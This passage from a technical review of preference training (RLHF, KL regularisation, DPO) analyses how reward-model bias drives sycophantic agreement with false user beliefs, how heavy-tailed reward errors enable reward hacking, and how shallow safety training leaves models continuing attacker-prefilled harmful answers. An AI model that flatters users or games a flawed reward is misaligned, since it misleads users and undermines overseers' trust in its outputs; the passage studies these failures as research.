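| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that raters' general preference for agreement is weak, and often reasonable because many users are right. The gap for invalid claims is largest in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. This fits the conjecture about self-agreement, although the three projects also differed in raters, instructions and topics.

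After reweighting, even a weak preference can greatly change a model's behaviour. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more validating response in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9 per cent, with no difference in the rest. The odds in favour of the more validating response were therefore 1.43 to 1. If a reward model learned this as a fixed bonus for agreement, the bonus would be about 0.35, and at β = 0.1 it would multiply the odds of agreeing by 35. A base model that agreed with a false claim 20 per cent of the time would then do so 90 per cent of the time, other things being equal. The preference may be sensible for valid claims, but a reward model that does not distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will apply the bonus to both.

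Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges. But AI judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against judges whose scoring instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges had instructions to downplay those values. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

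### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

A developer who can't remove the bias from the data can instead subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's rate.

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by exp(−λ/β), so the odds of agreement now change by a factor of (m₁/m₀)·exp(−λ/β). Setting this factor to one gives

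λ = β · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀, since agreement isn't growing then.

Of all the distributions that meet the limit, this one is closest in KL divergence to the original posterior. The divergence has two parts, one for the split between agreeing and correcting responses and one for the proportions within each group. A uniform penalty doesn't change the proportions within each group, so the second part is zero. The first part grows as the split moves away from the posterior's, so it is smallest when the split moves only far enough to meet the limit.

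In the earlier example, the penalty at β = 0.5 is about 3.0, and it brings the flaw's rate back down from 99 to 20 per cent but doesn't restore the original mix of flawed responses. The kind that the reward model overrated made up 5 per cent of flawed responses in the base model and makes up 99.9 per cent after the correction. If that kind is also the most persuasive, users could be worse off than with the base model, even though the error rate is the same.

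No one has yet tested the minimal penalty end to end. Shapira and colleagues describe this part of their work as theoretical and note that Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N with a cruder penalty. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) also uses a different correction, an agreement penalty that is one of several reward terms in GRPO training. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of preference training.

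The penalty would also need a detector that recognises both agreement and a false belief, or it would penalise agreement with users who are right. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples. That is good enough for measurement, but training against a detector rewards any response the detector misses. Estimating a separate λ for each prompt also takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty, which would allow agreement to grow on some prompts if it shrinks on others.

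### When reward errors have no ceiling

In the worked example, the worst overrated response scored 5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies what happens when overrated responses can score arbitrarily high. It treats the measured reward U as the sum of true utility V and an error X, and distinguishes error distributions by how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution isn't.

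The main theorem applies when the rewards of the base model's responses are heavy-tailed. For any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some distribution then achieves that average within the budget. One can build such a distribution by making responses that score above a very high threshold t slightly less rare.

Suppose the probability that a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, so the mean reward is 1.5. One response in a trillion then scores above 10,000. If reweighting makes such responses one in a thousand, and keeps the relative proportions the same above and below the threshold, the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. Responses above the threshold score 15,000 on average, so the mean reward rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations. If rewards were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the mean by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.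 With the heavy-tailed rewards, making responses that score above a million as common as one in 100,000 gives the same gain of 15 for only 0.0003 nats.

Nearly all the responses are still ordinary ones from the base model. If the extreme scores come from errors and true utility is light-tailed, average utility can't move far from the base model's as the divergence shrinks, even while the measured reward goes to infinity. The posterior also doesn't exist in this idealised case, because a heavy upper tail makes Z infinite for every β.

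The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* presents them as one family of high-scoring solutions among others, and says it is more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit. In that case, training could still bring real improvement.

For light-tailed errors the news is better, provided that error and utility are independent. The rate formula given earlier shows why. As 1/β increases, average utility changes at the rate

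Cov_π*(V, V + X) = Var_π*(V) + Cov_π*(V, X).

The weight exp((V + X)/β) splits into one factor for V and one for X, so if V and X are independent in the base model, they stay independent in the posterior. The last term is then zero, and utility keeps rising as long as responses differ in quality.

Independence is a strong assumption, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that it probably fails in practice. Suppose errors are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The paper uses this kind of dependence to explain the familiar finding that quality rises and then falls during training on a flawed reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-N and similar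 methods under broad conditions, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimization increases.

The available measurements suggest that ordinary reward models don't have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* used the Starling 7B reward model to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the paper also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1 per cent of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the reward by about 0.02. Scores on random tokens were harder to classify, and no search can cover every sequence.

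Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study the dangerous, heavy-tailed case, they had to create it by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty. Its measured reward generally kept rising, but its score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed.

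With Rényi divergence in place of KL, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. Rényi divergence depends on a power of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while KL depends only on the ratio's logarithm, so Rényi divergence penalizes making a very rare response common far more heavily. Best-of-N is also less prone to making such responses common, because it can't return an extreme response that it never drew.

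Zhang and colleagues also found heavy upper tails in unaltered scores when they trained a model to attack a reward model with nonsensical token strings. This is a reason to worry about reward models under attack, but it doesn't show that the theorem's assumption holds in ordinary use, because the assumption concerns responses drawn from the base model.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and select more cautiously where it is heavy. They rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the top, so their results can't settle the question either.

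In the covariance formula, a long tail of high scores does harm only if bad responses are in it, so we need to know which responses are in the tail as well as its shape. To find out, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring how true utility varies with a response's rank by score, especially among the top ranks. Stretching the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, leaves that measure unchanged.

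## How closely does KL-regularised RL reach the posterior?

The results so far hold for the exact posterior, but training only ever produces an approximation. For KL-regularised RL, the identity J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*) also measures the error. The posterior's own score is β·log Z(x), so

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*).

A model's distance from the posterior, in nats, equals its shortfall from the best possible score divided by β. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases several proofs on this identity. When β is small, a model can score close to the best possible and still be far from the posterior. A shortfall of 0.01 means a distance of 0.01 nats at β = 1, but 10 nats at β = 0.001.

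This divergence penalises a model far more for adding responses that are very unlikely under the posterior than for leaving out part of the posterior. A model that omits responses holding a tenth of the posterior's probability, and otherwise matches it, is only 0.1 nats away. A model that gives a tenth of its probability to responses that together have a one-in-a-million probability under the posterior is about 1.1 nats away. A network that can't represent the whole posterior will therefore tend to leave parts of it out.

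### Learning from its own samples

RL learns from the current model's own samples, so responses that don't appear in a batch have no direct effect on the update. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the basic algorithm learns nothing from a batch without a correct answer.

Training can go wrong even with unlimited samples. In the simplest model, each response has one adjustable score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient ascent on the reward then changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose the base model gives the best answer (reward 1) 17 per cent of the time and a slightly worse one (reward 0.9) 50 per cent of the time, and divides the rest among many wrong answers (reward 0). The average reward is 0.62, so the best answer's score rises at a rate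 of 0.17 × 0.38, or about 0.065, and the slightly worse answer's at 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first, although the posterior at β = 0.1 would raise it to 48 per cent. The KL penalty has no effect at the start of training because its gradient is zero at the base model.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. They prove that during training the average reward keeps rising while the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small, and that recovery takes exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward pulls the model back strongly only after optimal responses have become rare. Best-of-N would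 solve the same case with a handful of draws. The theorem concerns a single artificial prompt, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in real training.

Random sampling causes a different kind of loss. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a model that receives a reward of 1 for every response, with no average reward subtracted. Since all responses are rewarded equally, there is nothing to learn and the posterior equals the base model. But each batch over-represents some responses by chance, training on it alters the model slightly, and the next batch is sampled from the altered model. The errors average zero at each step but still accumulate, much as gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, the model's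 expected entropy, a measure of its variety, falls. The result holds even if every reward is −1.

### Stopping early

In the experiments by Song and Zhu described earlier, training moved the model as if β were about three times its nominal value. They repeated the safety-test task with seven other penalty strengths, and the fitted β was close to the nominal value when that was 1.5 or more, but not when the penalty was weaker. They attribute the mismatch to the limited number of training steps and sampled responses. This is plausible because a smaller β puts the posterior further from the base model, so the same amount of training covers a smaller fraction of the distance.

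A model that stops early in this way resembles the posterior for a larger β, so it keeps more of the base model than the developer asked for. These tasks had at most seven options at each step, which is close to the easiest setting for matching a posterior.

### When the penalty is not the intended one

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training programs estimate it from samples. For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. One common estimator, K1, is −log ρ. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which varies less from sample to sample than K1. Both give the right divergence on average.

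Training, however, needs the gradient of that average, and changing the weights changes both the estimate for a given response and how often the model produces that response. Adding the estimate to the loss accounts only for the change in the estimate, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the change in frequency. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each method.

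| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the reversed divergence at each token | Stable |

The popular algorithm GRPO puts K3 in the loss, so it doesn't aim at the usual posterior. For a one-token answer, its penalty is β·KL(π0‖π), with the two distributions swapped. Huang, Yan and colleagues derive the best distribution under a penalty of this form:

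π(y|x) = β · π0(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards still keep their prior odds, but the reward has a weaker effect. Suppose the base model answers correctly 1 per cent of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β = 0.1. The usual posterior is correct 99.6 per cent of the time, and the swapped version only 90 per cent. With longer responses the penalty applies at each token of the model's own text, so this formula is only a guide.

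Putting K1 in the reward produced the most accurate models. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage in accuracy over K3 in the loss averaged 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions. With Llama the figures were 16 and 4 per cent. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not distance from the posterior, so their results support using the correct gradient in practice but don't show how close it brings a model to the posterior.

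Large training runs are often asynchronous, so the model learns from responses written by a slightly older version of itself. None of the four forms of the KL penalty then has an unbiased gradient, though the two stable ones still prevented failures that occurred without a penalty.

### A reference that moves

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which stays frozen during RL, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). There are exceptions. Shah and colleagues used each model as they found it, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that iterative variants of GRPO can use the current model as the reference.

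Replacing the reference during training changes the target. If every round reaches its posterior, the exponents add up, as in the eight-round training described earlier. The result after m rounds is then proportional to π0·exp(m·r/β), the same as after a single round with β/m.

In the political example at β = 1, a second round would lower the odds against the neutral response from 3.3 to 1.2. After a third, the model would give the neutral response 69 per cent of the time.

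Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend these resets to remedy coverage collapse. A strong penalty keeps each round's target close to its starting point, so training can reach it, and the small improvements add up. They prove that if each round comes close enough to its target, then for most prompts the model's chance of producing an optimal response never falls below half the base model's. Their guarantees for complete algorithms assume that the network's internal features stay fixed and that the reward is a linear function of them.

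The equivalence with a smaller β holds only if every round reaches its posterior. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on summarisation. The table shows how often a stronger reward model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
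|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β that they tried matched the resets. They argue that long training between resets leads to weights where small changes hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. On general instructions, however, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two.

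*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a simpler reason for resets: the KL term gradually comes to dominate the loss and makes the updates smaller. If that were the whole explanation, lowering β should have worked as well as resets for Ackermann and colleagues.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as dropping it in reasoning training, and Kimi as keeping it for stability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of the two processors used. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in other languages, removing both the penalty and a late reset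 substantially lowered performance.

The KL penalty can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the reward. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with an automatic checker, it reached 52 per cent accuracy without a penalty and 44 per cent with one. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a language model as the judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 per cent with one.

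When β is zero, there is no KL penalty, and every distribution over the top-scoring responses scores equally well under the objective. The base model then affects the result only as the starting point for training. Training may preserve the base model's proportions among correct answers, but the objective no longer rewards keeping them.

### Where in the response the change falls

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so one can ask where along the response the model has changed. The posterior gives a standard for comparison. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's ways of completing a partial response s. Adding up the posterior probabilities of all the completions gives

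π*(next token | s) = π0(next token | s) · V(s with that token) / V(s).

The posterior changes a token's probability only if that token affects the reward the response is likely to receive. When the opening words of a refusal determine that reward, most of the change in probability should occur at those words.

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training often acted mostly on the first few tokens, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) recounts. That pattern alone is consistent with the formula, but it leaves a weakness when an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Suppose that, from there, the base model would complete the harmful answer 99 per cent of the time and back out 1 per cent of the time. With rewards of −3 and 1 and β = 0.5, the posterior would back out 97 per cent of the time. A model that has learned only to avoid the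 opening words will continue the harmful answer instead, which is an approximation error.

This error has little effect on the training objective, which weights each partial response by how often the current model produces it. If the model begins a harmful answer once in a million draws, an error of 10 nats in what follows adds only 0.00001 nats to the divergence. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason why training does little to correct the error. If a model strongly tends to continue a text consistently, changing its weights has only a weak effect on the probabilities of late tokens, so learning concentrates on the early tokens whatever the objective.

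More recent methods change the model's behaviour later into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum, which also improved resistance to attacks that supply the opening of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. Because both methods are designed to make deeper changes, their success shows that shallow training can be avoided but doesn't show that ordinary training now avoids it.

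*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that in reasoning tasks, RL with automatic checkers barely changed models' predictions at most token positions, often more than 80 per cent of them and in some cases more than 98. This held even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The posterior would also barely change the predictions at most positions, since few tokens decide whether an answer is correct, but sparse changes don't prove that training changed the right tokens by the right amount.

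### What training forgets

The posterior formula applies to one prompt at a time, and the RL objective includes only the prompts used in training. If a developer trains on mathematics, neither the reward nor the KL penalty directly preserves the model's ability in French. Whether the model keeps that ability depends on how changes to shared weights affect its responses to other prompts.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little forgetting on the training prompts. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) finds that, of all the ways to raise a model's success rate to a given level, the one with the smallest KL(π0‖π) keeps the base model's proportions among successful responses and among failures. With a right-or-wrong reward, the posterior has exactly this form. The link to forgetting depends on the assumption that forgetting grows with this divergence.

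*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* compares RL with supervised fine-tuning in a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If the old behaviour has weight w and the two never overlap, fine-tuning on new examples alone adds a loss of log[1/(1 − w)]. This loss is smallest when w is zero, so the old behaviour disappears even if the model had learned it perfectly. RL keeps the old behaviour at its weight in the target, but the target in this proof explicitly includes that behaviour, so the result doesn't show that RL would preserve something its target leaves out.

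The experiments mostly favour RL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to scientific questions. The model learned the task faster with supervised fine-tuning but forgot more, while RL preserved more of the base model's circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out particular computations. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction-following after RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models.

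It is less clear that staying close to the base model explains the advantage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports that Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to KL divergence from the initial model, but *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found that the divergence did not fully predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift differently and found nearly the same amount, about 0.011, after three kinds of training. A deliberately harsh supervised run retained 83 per cent of earlier performance, while a student distilled from the resulting model using the student's own outputs retained 95 per cent. RL lost only 0.002 on average, but it also learned little, raising accuracy on school mathematics from 44.8 to 47.2 per cent. The results suggest that training on the model's own outputs matters in itself.

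The choice of demonstrations matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the demonstrated ones. In its experiments, demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3 than in another Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model also beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, which tests difficult science questions outside the training task.

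*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, training on a new task lowers the average reward on an earlier task by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the new model from the old one on the earlier task. Small changes at each token add up, so 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens makes 1 nat, which allows a drop of up to 0.71. The usual KL penalty doesn't control this divergence, because it measures divergence in the other direction and on the new task's prompts.

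### Departures in both directions

Measured against the posterior for the original base model at the stated β, the departures fall into two groups.

| Keeps more of the base model | Keeps less of the base model |
|---|---|
| Too few training steps, which act like a larger β | Renewing the reference, which acts like a smaller β |
| GRPO's swapped penalty, which weakens the effect of the reward | Dropping the penalty, or putting K1 in the loss |
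| Partial responses that the model seldom writes, where its old habits survive | Sampling noise and limited capacity, which remove variety |
| | Coverage collapse, which makes the best responses rarer |

A single run can depart from the posterior in both directions, stopping too early to suppress a common bad habit and still losing an unusual good answer through sampling noise. A run with both faults may have the same total KL divergence from the base model as the posterior does, so a developer would have to compare the odds of particular responses before and after training to detect them.

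## Does DPO aim at the same posterior, and does it get there?

KL-regularised RL needs new samples throughout training, but DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

### From the posterior to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin by solving the posterior formula for the reward:

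r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the usual preference model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between two rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r⁺ − r⁻ = β · log[π*(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π*(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)].

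The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and look for the weights that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)]).

The quantity β·log(π/π0) is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside σ is the implicit margin. Training starts at the base model, where every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. Each step pushes log π(y⁺) up and log π(y⁻) down, with a weight of σ(−margin), which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weight, the model ended up repeating the same word.

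### When the two methods share an optimum

DPO and KL-regularised RL both have π* as their optimum if several conditions hold. Raters must choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and there must be enough comparisons to reveal the true proportions of their choices. The pairs must link all the responses the model could give, and the network must be able to represent π*. The base model must give every response some probability, as language models do. Finally, RL must use the same base model and β as DPO, with a reward model that has recovered the raters' rewards exactly. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) state in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods have the same objective in the limit of unlimited data.

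Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the shared optimum in terms of the raters. If a share α of them prefers y⁺, then

π*(y⁺|x)/π*(y⁻|x) = [π0(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁻|x)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, the usual setting in the original DPO experiments, a 60 per cent majority multiplies the base model's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A unanimous vote multiplies them by infinity at any β. Most preference datasets give only one choice per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. A network flexible enough to fit such data perfectly would drive the rejected responses towards zero probability, however large β was. Xia and colleagues warn that DPO can overfit nearly deterministic preferences in this way and ignore the KL term. A separate reward model learns from the same labels, but as long as its scores stay finite, the KL penalty still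 limits the RL stage that follows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

One of the original DPO experiments came fairly close to the ideal conditions. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. The pairs therefore came from the base model, and the rule behind the preferences was known. DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO.

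### What the pairs leave open

The loss for a pair depends on π only through the ratio π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x). If training made both responses ten times less likely, the loss wouldn't change, and the freed probability could go to any other response. The posterior doesn't allow this, because it fixes the odds between every two responses.

In RL, a response that becomes more common soon turns up in a batch, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO never samples from the model, so a response outside the data can become more likely without changing the loss. How likely such responses become depends on how the network generalises.

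*Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that DPO has no explicit regulariser, and cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that it can converge to a degenerate distribution. It also cites work by Song and colleagues in which DPO moves probability to responses that the base model would never select. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the same group found that, to be sure of reaching the optimum, methods that learn from fixed pairs need data covering the responses of every model that training might produce, while online RL needs data covering only the responses of the best model.

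An obvious fix is to add a KL penalty measured on the model's own new samples, as Song and colleagues do with DPO. *Beyond RLHF* also adds a KL penalty, but to a loss that leaves out the base model's probabilities. Its proof of convergence sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, so it doesn't show that the penalty helps.

### Preferred responses that become rarer

Sometimes the freed probability goes to responses that are the opposite of what the developer wanted. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

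They produced it with one-token answers to a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one pair. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No after a space |
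| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

The cause lies in the network's last layer, which scores each token by the dot product of the token's vector and a vector h that represents the text so far. As *MetaSteer* (2026) explains, the log-probability gap between a preferred token and a rejected one is h·(v⁺ − v⁻), where v⁺ and v⁻ are their vectors, and training pushes h in the direction v⁺ − v⁻. As a simplified example, suppose the token vectors lie on a line from denial to assent, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, towards assent. Moving h by one unit lowers the score of Never by 2 and that of No by 1, and raises that of Yes by 1. The probability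 of No relative to Never rises by a factor of e, which lowers the loss, but the probability of Yes relative to No rises by a factor of e².

Pairs of similar responses are therefore risky. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by summing the vectors h over every token, giving H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the rejected one. Their score is H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖². They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Training on higher-scoring subsets reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on low-scoring subsets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

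The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. They labelled refusals as preferred over compliance and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If every refusal has a higher reward than every harmful answer, the posterior must refuse more often than the base model, so the fall was an approximation error.

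Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses did. The method still worked when up to 15 per cent of the pairs were kept, but that means discarding most of the data. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) instead constrains the network's hidden states during training. This limited the fall in the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses, and the implicit rewards ranked pairs about as accurately as under DPO.

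### A wrong ranking can count as progress

Suppose the base model gives the preferred answer 1 per cent of the time and the rejected one 20 per cent, and DPO with β = 0.1 changes these to 2 and 5 per cent.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| After training | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Implicit reward | 0.07 | −0.14 | varies |

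The implicit rewards are 0.1·log 2 for the preferred answer and 0.1·log(1/4) for the rejected one, so the margin is 0.21 in the right direction and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.59. Yet the rejected answer is still 2.5 times as likely as the preferred one. The rejected answer lost 15 percentage points of probability, but only one went to the preferred answer, and the other 14 went to responses outside the pair.

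Chen and colleagues prove that the order flips only when the loss falls to −log σ(β·c), where c is the logarithm of the base model's odds against the preferred response. In the example, c is log 20, about 3.0, so the loss must fall to 0.55. Long responses can be much harder to reorder because differences in log-probability add up over their tokens. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

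Training can succeed and still leave the two answers in the wrong order. If 55 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, the posterior odds are also about 2 to 5, so the trained model has the right ratio. If 60 per cent prefer it, the posterior odds are nearly 3 to 1 in its favour, and the trained model's odds are too low.

To separate these cases, Chen and colleagues compared actual models with the calculated optimum. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They measured it on AlpacaFarm comparisons, first using the probability of the whole response and then using a per-token average. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β.

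| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The last two models went through RLHF, so low accuracy isn't unique to DPO. The first column makes the models look worse than they are, because raters tend to prefer longer responses and every extra token lowers a response's probability. The models also may not have been trained on these comparisons, in which case the gap partly reflects different data.

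A second experiment avoids that problem by using the training pairs themselves. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with the HH-RLHF data. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened margins on pairs that the base model already ordered correctly.

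However, training until the rankings are right can lower the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

### Changing the role of the base model

DPO gives a pair less weight as the model improves on the base model, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, with β = 1, the base model's log-odds for the preferred response are −3 and the current model's are −1, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. With β = 0.1, it would be 0.45. The problem is therefore serious only when β is large or the base model's preference for the wrong response is very strong.

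A better base model helps only to a limited extent. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and even the best aligned of them gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45 per cent of pairs.

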